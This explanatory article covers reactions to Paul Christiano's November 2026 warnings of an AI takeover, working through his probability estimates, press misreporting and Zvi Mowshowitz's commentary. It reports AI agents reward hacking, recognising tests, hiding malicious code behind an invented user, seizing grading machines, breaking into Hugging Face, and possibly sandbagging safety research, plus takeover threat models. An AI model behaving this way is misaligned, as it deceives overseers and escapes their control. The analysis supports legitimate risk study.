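# Responses to Paul Christiano's November 2026 Warnings of an AI Takeover

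## What did Paul Christiano warn of in November 2026?

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take control of events away from people within three years, and that some of this risk was only months away. He made the case in three public lectures in Toronto, added figures and a proposal in a podcast interview the following week, and stood by it on CNN later in the month. At the time, he sat on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and builds the kind of system he was describing.

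Christiano works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. He founded and runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the inner workings of neural networks. He has also worked on evaluating AI models for the US government, first at the AI Safety Institute and then at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), reported on 9 September that he would also be a director of the company, but the OpenAI Foundation described his role there as a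 non-voting observer. He remains a government adviser but recuses himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

He explained the move in a *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026), which he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. Most of the November argument is already there, with estimates of 4% over one year and 15% over three for a catastrophic loss of control. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, was on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. (A reader who asked in the comments what the committee can actually do got an answer from another, who quoted OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General: the committee may halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds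 would allow it.)

### The lectures, the podcast and the CNN interview

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, hosts the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series on AI safety. The organiser's programme, the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, lists Christiano at the John W. H. Bassett Theatre in Toronto on the evenings of Monday 9 to Wednesday 11 November. He spoke on Monday about what is and is not working in alignment, on Tuesday about staying in control of AI that improves itself, and on Wednesday about governance and international cooperation. Panels followed the first two lectures, and Hinton joined the moderator for a conversation after the last.

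Press accounts differ on these dates and on whether the series was new. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, put the opening lecture on Tuesday. EconoTimes, in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), gave 13 November as the end of the series. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, called the lectures inaugural, while the Canadian journalist Paul Wells, in *Driverless* (2026), called them the second annual series. Wells also transcribed the opening minutes of the Monday lecture, in which Christiano stated his main claims.

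On 16 November, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts long interviews with researchers, released a 99-minute podcast interview with Christiano. He also published a transcript. Patel introduced Christiano as speaking "as a private citizen" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano stressed this too and said he was not reporting the board's views, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

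Anderson Cooper's CNN interview with Christiano took place on about 24 November, based on a political newsletter of 7 December that placed it 13 days earlier (Hopkins, 2026, *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim*). Hopkins mostly paraphrases and frames his account as a murder mystery, so it is a much better guide to what Christiano covered than to how he put it. Cooper began by reading Christiano's words from Toronto back to him, and Christiano did not retreat from them.

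### What he claimed

Christiano opened the first lecture by saying he thinks there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called "the most important sentence". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. He said that a person who tried to stop them, such as himself, a member of the audience or Donald Trump, would get about as far as a lone individual trying to stop the US military.

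That definition does not require anyone to die. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition, or shortly afterwards if people could not keep the environment habitable. But he said it would also be a disaster if everyone survived a takeover, because it would end "human sovereignty and self-determination".

Christiano told the audience that the risk of an AI takeover was hard to quantify, but he put the chance of one within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way they can. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that he does not expect companies to go quite that fast. He hopes governments will force them to slow down, but "even with realistic policy responses, the risk remains exceptionally high". The line that made the headlines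 was his claim that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room is "an AI accident".

He also said there is "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", though much of the risk lies further out. He based this on the previous three to six months, which he called "extremely alarming" to people who had been following the field closely. He thought they had seen roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened.

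Patel pressed him for a number on the short-term risk of losing control to AI. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them down. He separately gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within one year if development continues on its current path and nobody slows down. He also said it was an urgent priority to find out whether the world is three, six or twelve months away from AI that could overthrow a government. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this remark at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

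Last, Christiano proposed that AI companies pause algorithmic progress until their security is good enough to keep thieves from taking the results. Algorithmic progress means developing better training methods, which yield more capable AI from the same computing power. When discussing work on algorithms that outsiders could quickly steal, he told Patel, "I think they should stop that right now." He guessed that the security fixes would take months at least, and possibly six to 12. Constantin reported that Christiano admitted few people share this view, but that he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic, its main American rival, agreed on one.

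He had described the slowdown a little differently in Toronto, where he said it meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while developers build better safeguards, but not abandoning AI (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

### The argument behind the claims

Christiano describes a sequence of events in which AI systems automate AI research, the automation sets off an intelligence explosion, alignment fails somewhere along the way, and people notice too late to slow down. He wrote most of this out in September and went through it again with Patel.

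Christiano's warning begins with AI systems taking over AI research. AI companies already give these systems a growing share of their development work, and in his September statement Christiano cited a prediction by OpenAI that AI might be able to do all of it within 18 months. His own forecast ranged from several months to several years. According to Hopkins, he suggested on CNN that AI systems may become good at building better AI before they become good at anything else. To illustrate the pace of progress, he said that AI had recently done in a few weeks what human mathematicians might do in a decade.

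When AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, each advance can speed up the next. People in the field call the resulting rapid growth in AI ability an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its models somewhat better. The discovery wouldn't make human researchers any smarter, but if the researchers are AI models, it improves them or lets the company run more of them, so they find the next improvement sooner.

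But discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and experiments need computing power, which is limited. Christiano called the existing evidence "very uncertain" but read it as suggesting that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, he wrote, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the network design that underlies today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

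Christiano also warned about what such a system might try to do. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which means setting tasks, scoring the results and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. A system trained this way may learn reward hacking, which is scoring well in training by exploiting the grading instead of doing the intended task. Christiano fears that a more capable AI that pursues reward, or some goal that went along with reward in training, could have a motive to undermine human control, gather power and resources, and cover its tracks.

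He illustrated this with recent cases. In Toronto, as Field reported, he described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the code's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and invented a second user to vouch for the request. On CNN he described a July 2026 incident in which, in Hopkins' retelling, an OpenAI model cheated on a test, concluded that it would probably be punished, and launched a cyber operation to seize the machines that were grading it. Christiano worries that a system that is caught might learn that it has to avoid getting caught next time.

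According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the answer during the intelligence explosion, but that would mean relying on systems whose own alignment is in doubt.

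People might not notice the failure in time. Developers test their models for problems, but Christiano told the Toronto audience that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the examiner wants. Good behaviour in a test is therefore a poor guide to later behaviour. He also told Patel that the industry's risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

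He expected the confusion to be worse outside the laboratory. In the Tuesday lecture, he said that an AI system working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government then took drastic steps to shut the system down, ordinary people could not easily tell whether the problem was the AI, a government abusing AI, or a technology company abusing it. Gibbs quoted him as saying, "It's going to be very unclear what is happening."

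Even if somebody did notice, slowing down would by then be "very costly and painful", Christiano told Patel. One reason is the lack of time, since he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Another is competition, in which each company tells itself that someone else will carry on if it stops. He dwelt most on theft. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so whoever copies them has the model. If a company built something very powerful and held it back for safety, the weights or the methods behind them might well leak or be stolen, and a rival country could use them to continue the work. The United States would then have to choose between continuing work it believed to be unsafe and watching an adversary continue it. Gibbs reported that Christiano counted this among the most likely routes to "an extremely bad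 situation".

His argument for acting now depends on this last step. He said in Toronto, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He concluded that developers should slow down immediately, until they have built the means to slow down later.

### The main responses

Some people had answered Christiano before November, among them the LessWrong readers who argued under his September statement about whether he should have joined the board at all. Others reached similar conclusions on their own account: Dellinger quoted posts by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who each feared disaster within a year. The main responses to the November claims themselves, in order of date, were these:

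- **12 November:** Dellinger, in the technology magazine *Gizmodo*, asked whether Christiano was doing enough about a danger he believed in.
- **12 November:** Wells wrote that the lectures had made the risk feel "more real and urgent" to him.
- **16 November:** Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argued that Christiano's seat on the board undermines his position.
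- **16 November:** Patel, in the interview itself, asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.
- **20 November:** Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the podcast section by section and urged readers to hear all of it.
- **7 December:** Hopkins told his readers that he believed Christiano and that they should put pressure on their elected leaders.

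## What do his probabilities mean, and were they reported correctly?

Between September and November 2026, Christiano gave at least seven probability estimates, which are easy to mix up. Most are for a takeover, but one is for superintelligence. Some cover one year and others three, and several apply only if developers go as fast as they can.

| Where he gave it | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
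|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | 4% | catastrophic loss of control | one year | none |
| September statement | 15% | catastrophic loss of control | three years | none |
| Toronto | about 50% | AI takeover | three years | developers build as fast as they can, in the easiest way |
| Toronto | "exceptionally high" | AI takeover | three years | realistic policy responses |
| Podcast | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | none stated |
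| Podcast | "significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | one year | full speed, without precautions that cost much time |
| Podcast | about a third | superintelligence | one year | current path, nobody slows down |

The September figures are what Christiano calls "all-things-considered" estimates, so they already allow for the chance that companies or governments slow down. The 50% is a conditional probability because it assumes that nobody slows down. The one-third chance of superintelligence is also conditional. The 10% from the podcast looks like an overall estimate, because Christiano gave it first and then added that the risk would be higher at full speed.

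The numbers alone don't show whether he became more worried between September and November. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a statement about orders of magnitude. September's 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in multiples, where the halfway point is about 3.2%, but it is closer to 1% in percentage points, where the halfway point is 5.5%. His words are clearer. He told Patel that the danger had gone from a hypothetical one at some future point to "a pretty severe risk" within six to 12 months.

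### Working the arithmetic

The even chance of a takeover within three years implies a risk of about 21% a year if the risk is the same every year, because the chance of getting through all three years without a takeover is then (1 − 0.21)³, or about one half. The constant rate is an assumption, but it fits Christiano's remark that much of the risk lies further out, since 21 of the 50 percentage points would fall in the first year and 29 in the next two.

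The podcast's 10% is an overall estimate, while the 50% over three years assumes full speed. At full speed, Christiano put the first-year risk at "significantly more" than 10%. If he meant 15%, the risk in each of the next two years would have to be about 23% to reach 50% overall, and if he meant 20%, it would have to be about 21%, which is barely a rise. Using 10% for the first year would raise the later figures to about 25% each, because 0.9 × 0.745² ≈ 0.5, and make the danger seem to more than double after twelve months.

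The two September figures can be combined safely because both are unconditional and come from the same footnote. A 4% risk in the first year and a 15% risk over three years imply a risk of about 6% in each of the next two years. So in September Christiano expected the yearly risk to grow modestly.

The podcast figures also contain an implied estimate of how dangerous superintelligence would be once it existed. Suppose that AI cannot take over within the year unless someone builds superintelligence within the year. Then:

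chance of takeover = chance of superintelligence × chance of takeover given superintelligence

If the left side is more than 10% and the chance of superintelligence is one third, the last term must be above 30%. The last term is 45% if "significantly more" means 15%, and 60% if it means 20%.

This step requires both figures to depend on the same condition, and they nearly do, since "full speed ahead" and "if we do not slow" describe much the same world. It also assumes that only superintelligence could take over, which is less certain, because a system might be able to overthrow a government without being much better than humans at almost everything. If the risk of takeover were 3% even in a year without superintelligence, that would account for two of the ten percentage points, and the implied danger of superintelligence would start at 24% instead of 30%.

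The result also covers only takeovers that happen before the year ends. Superintelligence that arrives in the eleventh month has only a month to take over, so the long-run risk it poses should be higher than 30%. Christiano evidently agrees, since he wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai board* that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

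Conditional and overall estimates do fit together, but only with one more number, which is the chance that the condition holds. The overall risk is the risk at full speed times the chance of full speed, plus the risk with some slowing times the chance of some slowing. Take the 50% at full speed and September's overall 15%. Even if slowing down removed the danger completely, full speed could have at most a 30% chance, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If slowing down still left a 10% risk, full speed could have only about a one-in-eight chance. Either Christiano thought in September that all-out racing was fairly unlikely, or he no longer held to 15% by November. (He has not said which, and he may have been rounding heavily both times.)

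The missing number matters a lot when comparing people's overall worries, because two people can accept all of Christiano's conditional estimates and still disagree widely about the overall risk if they expect companies and governments to act differently. Mowshowitz thinks it likely that developers will not slow down significantly, so for him Christiano's conditional figures are close to unconditional forecasts.

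### Is an AI accident the likeliest cause of death?

Christiano's line about an "AI accident" is about the most likely single cause of death for most members of his audience. It covers their whole lives, not just the next three years, and the most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50%.

Dellinger compared the claim with the three leading causes of death in the United States: heart disease, cancer and unintentional injuries. Heart disease and cancer each account for roughly a fifth of American deaths, and cancer accounts for about a quarter in Canada, where Christiano was speaking. To be the most likely cause of death, an AI accident only has to be more likely than the largest of the other causes, not all of them combined. If that cause kills a fifth of the people whom AI does not kill, AI becomes the leading cause once the chance of dying from it exceeds one in six, or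 about 17%. If it kills a quarter, the threshold is 20%. A listener could therefore accept Christiano's claim in full and still think they had about an 80% chance of dying of something else.

The ranking also depends on how one groups the causes of death. Counting strokes together with heart disease raises the probability another cause needs in order to rank high, and splitting cancer by organ lowers it.

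Christiano estimated the chance of a takeover, not of death, and said only that it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die in one. If a listener would have an even chance of surviving a takeover, the full-speed figure implies a 25% chance of death within three years, which is above 17%. September's figure of 15% implies only 7.5%. For the risk of death to reach 17%, the chance of a takeover at some point in the listener's life would have to be about a third, so much of the risk would have to come after 2029. Christiano may well believe that, but he gave no figure for those years. The claim is therefore sound if development goes at full speed, but otherwise it depends on a longer forecast that he didn't state.

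The comparison gives a different result over a single year. Fewer than one in a hundred Americans die of any cause in a typical year. On the same assumption about survival, even the 4% from September means a 2% chance of being killed by AI within twelve months, which is more than most adults' risk from everything else combined. Dellinger's paraphrase, that AI could "soon" become deadlier than any of the three leading causes, is therefore fair to Christiano's numbers. But heart disease kills a similar number of people every year, whereas a 4% risk of takeover means a 96% chance that nobody dies of one and a 4% chance of an event that might kill a vast number of people.

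### How the press shortened the claims

Most of the coverage kept Christiano's conditions somewhere in the text and lost them in the headline.

Wells took the warning seriously, but his article had the worst headline. Its subtitle attributed to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had called AI the most likely cause of death, which doesn't mean that death from AI is probable. The subtitle also equates a takeover with mass death, although Christiano had said a takeover would be a disaster even if everyone lived. The article itself is accurate. It applies the coin flip to the fastest possible development and quotes Christiano's remark that much of the risk is further in the future.

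The headline on Gibbs's *Newsweek* report has "you" where Christiano said "most people in this room". This small change matters because the claim is about a lifetime, and an 85-year-old reader has far fewer years left in which to experience an AI accident than a student in the audience. Gibbs mentions the need to be able to slow or stop AI, but she gives no probability and does not say that Christiano's odds depend on how fast developers go.

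Constantin's headline in The Next Web put the risk for the next year at "about 10%". This makes a rough comparison sound like a measurement, but it gets the event and the period right, and the article also gives the full-speed figure and the condition on superintelligence.

EconoTimes reported the figures better than any other outlet did in so little space. Its headline includes the three-year period, the 50% figure and a condition, and the article explains that the one-year and three-year figures cover different periods and that the three-year figure is conditional. But its wording of the condition is loose. Labs that "fail to take proactive steps" might take no special safety measures while still moving at an ordinary pace, and Christiano was talking about building as quickly as possible.

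Patel's title, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", is about what AI systems will be able to do, not what they will do. It gives no probability or condition, but "could" is fair for something his guest gave a one-in-three chance, and the summary below it adds "absent any slowing down". Mowshowitz opened with a 50% chance of disaster "if we press ahead as fast as we can". He kept the condition on speed but left out the three-year period, so someone who read only his opening might think the forecast covered just the next year, or all time. The Swedish statistician Häggström (2026) gave no percentages in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. He provided a very good one-sentence summary of the podcast, writing that a takeover "may plausibly happen" within 6 to 12 months unless people act very quickly, and noting that Christiano had stressed how uncertain the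 timing is.

Wilkins, in *Futurism*, got the most wrong. His first sentence says that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over "the next year or so". Christiano's coin flip covered three years and applied to the most reckless course, a condition that Wilkins's article includes only two paragraphs later, inside a quotation. Wilkins then attributes to Christiano the claim that there is perhaps a 20% chance that within a year "you are dead or enslaved" or suffering from the collateral damage. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said this, and the *Gizmodo* article that Wilkins links to as his source credits him.

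A day later, 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) repeated the misattribution in Ukrainian, presenting the 20% as Christiano's number. The estimate of 20% within a year is Shlegeris's. It is higher than Christiano's for the same period and also broader, since it counts wars and the release of bioweapons.

### Can numbers like these guide policy?

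Christiano's figures are one man's judgement, even when they are quoted correctly with their periods and conditions. He wrote in September that he used percentages to state subjective beliefs and to communicate "roughly how big I think the problem is", and that he was not claiming to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of this kind. A forecaster can base a probability on a record of similar events, as an insurer does with house fires, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path. They held that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have neither basis and are only feelings expressed as numbers.

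Much of this applies to Christiano's figures too. There are no past AI takeovers to count. His forecasts will also be hard to score, because an estimate for full-speed development can be tested only if developers go at full speed. If governments make companies slow down and no takeover has happened by November 2029, the 50% will be neither confirmed nor refuted.

The usual reply is that decisions have to rest on some estimate, written down or not. A government that does nothing about AI takeover is acting as if the risk were small, and it has no better grounds for that belief than Christiano has for his. In an August essay, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and says it could run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This precedent shows that officials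 can work with events that have no long record. But it helps more with estimating the size of the loss than its probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor were disputing the probability.

How precise a probability needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose, as a guess, that a six-month pause would cut the risk of a takeover in the coming year by a fifth. If the risk is 10%, the pause removes two percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a takeover would be more than 50 times as bad as the delay. If the risk is 4%, the takeover must be more than 125 times as bad. Most people who understand what Christiano means by a takeover would probably accept either ratio, so the gap between his September and November figures hardly matters here. If the risk is 0.01%, the ratio is 50,000, and the case for the pause is much more open to dispute.

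The most serious form of the objection is that nobody can tell a risk of 10% from one of 0.01%. Christiano can answer this only with his reasons for thinking that each step towards a takeover is likely. The percentages add nothing to those reasons, but they show listeners how seriously he takes them, which "high risk" alone would not, since some people would call 1% high and others 60%.

The LessWrong post *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026), published a few days before the lectures, makes a different complaint about such numbers. ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends civilisation or causes a comparable catastrophe.) Its author, a lawyer who spent five years suing companies over dangerous products and later lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, thinks the danger is real but that a single percentage describes it badly. The post compares a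 percentage to a distance and argues that what matters is speed, meaning whether developers can find and fix each new danger before it does harm. Conditional estimates have the same fault.

The post proposes rating each company's risk management from −2 to +7. At −2, a company punishes people for trying to make AI safer, and at 0 it has no consistent view. At 2, it eventually repairs what went wrong with earlier models. At 4, it also looks for the flaws in its own reasoning that let the failure happen, and at 7 it gathers positive evidence that its defences have no gaps. The author rates OpenAI's conduct during 2026 between −1 and 2.5, and Anthropic's between 1 and 3 for the period around the April release of its model Claude Mythos. The US Navy's nuclear submarine programme gets a 5, with some features of a 6.

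The scale still relies on subjective probability. The author explains it by saying that an optimist might think level 2 is enough for even odds of aligning superintelligence, while a pessimist might require level 6, and these are again conditional probabilities. But the levels give some indication of what a company would be doing, which a listener has to guess for "full speed" and "realistic policy responses", the two cases Christiano distinguished in Toronto. The scale also separates disagreement about how hard alignment is from disagreement about how carefully companies are behaving, which a single percentage combines.

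Outsiders can check some of the behaviour, and in September Christiano himself asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused training for about two weeks. The author rates this at 2.5 rather than 3, because two weeks was probably too short to make sure that the repairs worked. People can use dates and documents to dispute that rating. Other parts of the scale are harder to check from outside. The author believes that the typical engineer at Meta or OpenAI has never opened a safety policy to find out what it said, and asks anyone who has worked at such a company and seen otherwise to get in touch.

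## What did Zvi Mowshowitz make of the warning?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional Magic: The Gathering player, writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers AI in a long weekly issue and in posts on single subjects. He also has influence outside the newsletter. In *AI #196* (2026), he wrote that people trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in.

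Mowshowitz accepted Christiano's warning. He called Christiano's remarks to Patel an excellent speech, said their content mattered more than his own commentary, and repeated the estimates for the coming year without disputing them. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that the post was already in the queue by the morning of 19 November, three days after the interview came out.

### Whose words are whose

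Mowshowitz writes his posts about podcasts as nested lists, so readers can easily misattribute lines from them. The top-level bullets paraphrase the speakers, and the bullets beneath them are his own comments. He uses quotation marks only for direct quotes and leaves some points out. The nine section titles in the Christiano post come from Patel's transcript, so the one about China stealing a superintelligence's weights is not evidence of what Mowshowitz thinks of China.

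Mowshowitz's earlier post, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, shows how readers could confuse his views with those of the person he is discussing. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said that if anyone had the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre, everyone would know. Mowshowitz objected that the geniuses might be capable and misaligned enough to hide their existence, or that a company might have them and keep quiet. A reader who missed the change of speaker would think Amodei had said a company could conceal such a system, when he had said nearly the opposite.

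Mowshowitz's views are especially easy to confuse with Christiano's because the two men agree so often. The post opens by saying that "we" should pause, but this comes just after the words "Paul Christiano has a message for us", so Mowshowitz is reporting Christiano's message. When he later writes that even "those of us expecting fast were wrong", he is speaking for himself and people who share his views. He also prints long passages of the transcript next to his paraphrases, and comparing the two is the best way to find out what he added.

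### What he added

Mowshowitz's biggest addition is a second condition for ending the pause. Christiano asked companies to stop working on better algorithms until they could protect the results from thieves. In Mowshowitz's summary, the pause lasts until "our security and alignment are ready". Christiano expected the security work to take months, but nobody has a comparable estimate for alignment, so Mowshowitz's version of the pause might last many years.

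Christiano may well want the longer pause. In Toronto he spoke of not training bigger models while developers build better safeguards, which sounds closer to Mowshowitz's version. But a company could find the argument about theft convincing, agree to the short pause and refuse the long one. Anyone who knew the proposal only from Mowshowitz's opening paragraph wouldn't realise that the short pause was an option.

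Mowshowitz also added the forecast that it "seems likely" developers will not slow down much. In the passage he was paraphrasing, Christiano said that people would probably need to slow the process in some way, but didn't predict whether they would.

That forecast would push Mowshowitz's overall estimate above Christiano's. Suppose that Christiano's "significantly more" than 10% at full speed means 15%, and that "likely" means 80%. Full-speed development then adds 0.8 × 15% = 12% to the risk over the year, before counting any danger if developers slow down. Christiano's rough overall figure of 10% allows at most a two-thirds chance of full speed (0.10 ÷ 0.15), even if slowing down removed the danger entirely. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, since both men were speaking loosely, but Mowshowitz seems somewhat more pessimistic than Christiano about what companies will do.

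Christiano worried that an attempt to go slowly would fail because outsiders could steal the work. Mowshowitz's paraphrase makes a smaller addition, "even if we can coordinate such an attempt", which raises an earlier obstacle, since the companies would first have to agree to slow down. Christiano sounded more hopeful about that, telling Patel that a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one.

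Christiano also said that the transition to superintelligence was very unlikely to look smooth. Mowshowitz went further, saying that such a fast transition would not be smooth even if it went "maximally well". He didn't explain why, but if AI much better than people at almost everything arrived within months, it would upset employment, military planning and financial markets before anyone could change a law, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. So even people who expect alignment to be easy would have a reason to want more time.

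### "Except for the timing"

Mowshowitz wrote that, except for the timing, Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, and that the dynamics are "all very classic". He meant this as support for the argument. People worked out years ago that systems trained to score well might learn to cheat and then to hide it, and developers now report both.

He had said something similar about the July attack on Hugging Face. According to *Pick Your Poison*, Cognitive Revolution's summary of a podcast episode he was a guest on, he called the attack a total victory for LessWrong in the sense that everything had gone the way people there predicted.

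But an argument can also stay the same for ten years because little has happened to test it. The predicted cheating and concealment have now been documented. The later steps, in which AI speeds up AI research and a system ends up beyond anyone's control, are as untested as in 2016, and the success of the early predictions supports them only indirectly.

"Timing" also covers both when powerful AI arrives and how fast things change once it does. Christiano was known for expecting fairly gradual change. In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI takeoff, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so people would see the transformation coming. By November 2026 he was talking about months. This shift is significant because most of his case for slowing down now depends on how little warning people would get.

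Mowshowitz admitted that he had misjudged the speed of AI progress. He described a long debate between people who expected fast progress and people who thought it would be slow or had already stalled, and concluded that progress had been faster than either side expected. He overstated this by writing that it was faster than "anyone" predicted, because Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist within two years. The admission is still useful as a statement about his own camp. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress should predict earlier dates, but they should also be less sure of those dates, including a forecast for the next twelve months.

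Mowshowitz had shown some of that caution the day before. He wrote on 19 November that if trends continue and nobody slows down, we might see superintelligent AI researchers within a year, or even AI that can do all remote work or overthrow governments, but that "we also might not". That fits Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within the year. Still, an AI system could outdo every human at AI research and be unable to overthrow a government. Christiano's argument needs an intelligence explosion to get from the first capability to the second.

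### The rest of the interview's subjects

That year, Mowshowitz also discussed most of the interview's other topics. He was responding to other events, not to Christiano, but his remarks show where the two men agree and disagree.

Christiano's main example on CNN of why an AI system would try to seize control was the Hugging Face attack. The host of Cognitive Revolution asked Mowshowitz how to interpret the same event, which could mean either that OpenAI was reckless or that something is wrong with the way such systems work. The host pointed out that the more careful OpenAI turns out to have been, the more frightening the result is.

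Mowshowitz answered that both readings were true and that people should be grateful for the recklessness. Poor security let the failure happen in an easy, preventable form, but it also gave everyone an excuse to dismiss the event as incompetence. If Christiano is right that a system may learn from being caught to avoid it next time, failures this easy to see will not continue for long, and people who use the excuse will have wasted the clearest warnings they will get.

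Mowshowitz and Christiano share a premise about theft. On 3 December, in a discussion of new discoveries in cryptography in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz said that some abilities AI gains may have terrifying consequences, especially if the closed models of American firms did not have a large lead. A theft would wipe out such a lead overnight. A pause would also use it up, but more slowly, so anyone who values the lead as Mowshowitz does has to ask how much of it they would lose.

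Mowshowitz had argued for stopping before Christiano gave his lectures. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, published on 2 November, Mowshowitz (2026) answered the essayist Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but objects to campaigners who push mainly or only for companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Mowshowitz argued that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He said anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason". He granted that the two positions differed less in practice than they seemed to.

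Christiano estimates a risk and proposes a specific pause to reduce it, whereas Mowshowitz starts from a rule. One of his section titles calls building such a thing "deontologically evil", which means wrong whatever good might come of it. The rule is attractive because nobody has to settle whether the risk is 4% or 10%. But the word "might" in the rule needs a threshold, since a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would not stop most people from doing something useful. Applying that threshold takes an estimate like Christiano's.

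The rule also raises a question about Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He doesn't train models, and his public warnings raise awareness. But in another section title, Mowshowitz says that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Someone who believes that would want to know why Christiano expects to do more good from inside.

In the issue of 19 November, Mowshowitz advised readers to ask first whether they would ideally want a pause, and only then how to bring one about. This distinction is useful for Christiano's argument, because the theft of model weights belongs to the second question. If stolen weights would defeat a pause, that is a reason to fix security, but it doesn't show that continuing at full speed would be better if security were good.

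Patel and Christiano also discussed whether an AI system trained entirely inside a data centre could cope with the outside world. Christiano thought it could still become something people had very little chance of competing with or controlling. In his 3 December issue, Mowshowitz made the broader claim that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered, and that anyone who lists the only things it will do is reasoning from a bad premise. Cryptography is a good example of AI surprising people, but it is weak evidence that a model could cope outside the data centre, because a model can check its own mathematics without leaving it. Running a company or winning a war depends on people and events that a model cannot test as easily.

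Mowshowitz had already accepted the evidence from METR, an evaluation organisation, that prompted Patel's puzzle about slowing revenue growth. In *AI #194* (2026), he ranked METR's report on the acceleration of AI research among the three big stories of the week of the lectures.

A week earlier, in *AI #193* (2026), Mowshowitz had quoted a sentence from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The company said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. He found it "highly scary" that a company would put this in such a document. Companies have mixed motives in a prospectus, since they can be sued for leaving out a serious risk and fast progress appeals to investors. The sentence is about the speed of research and doesn't address Patel's question of how soon customers will pay for the results.

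### The plan to let AI solve alignment

The last part of the interview dealt with the plan to leave alignment to the AI systems themselves. Mowshowitz had just reported, in his issue of 12 November, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That is bad for the plan whatever the cause. If the model is simply worse at safety research than at other work, AI will speed up dangerous research more than safety research. If it is deliberately holding back, then it is misaligned, which is the problem people want it to solve.

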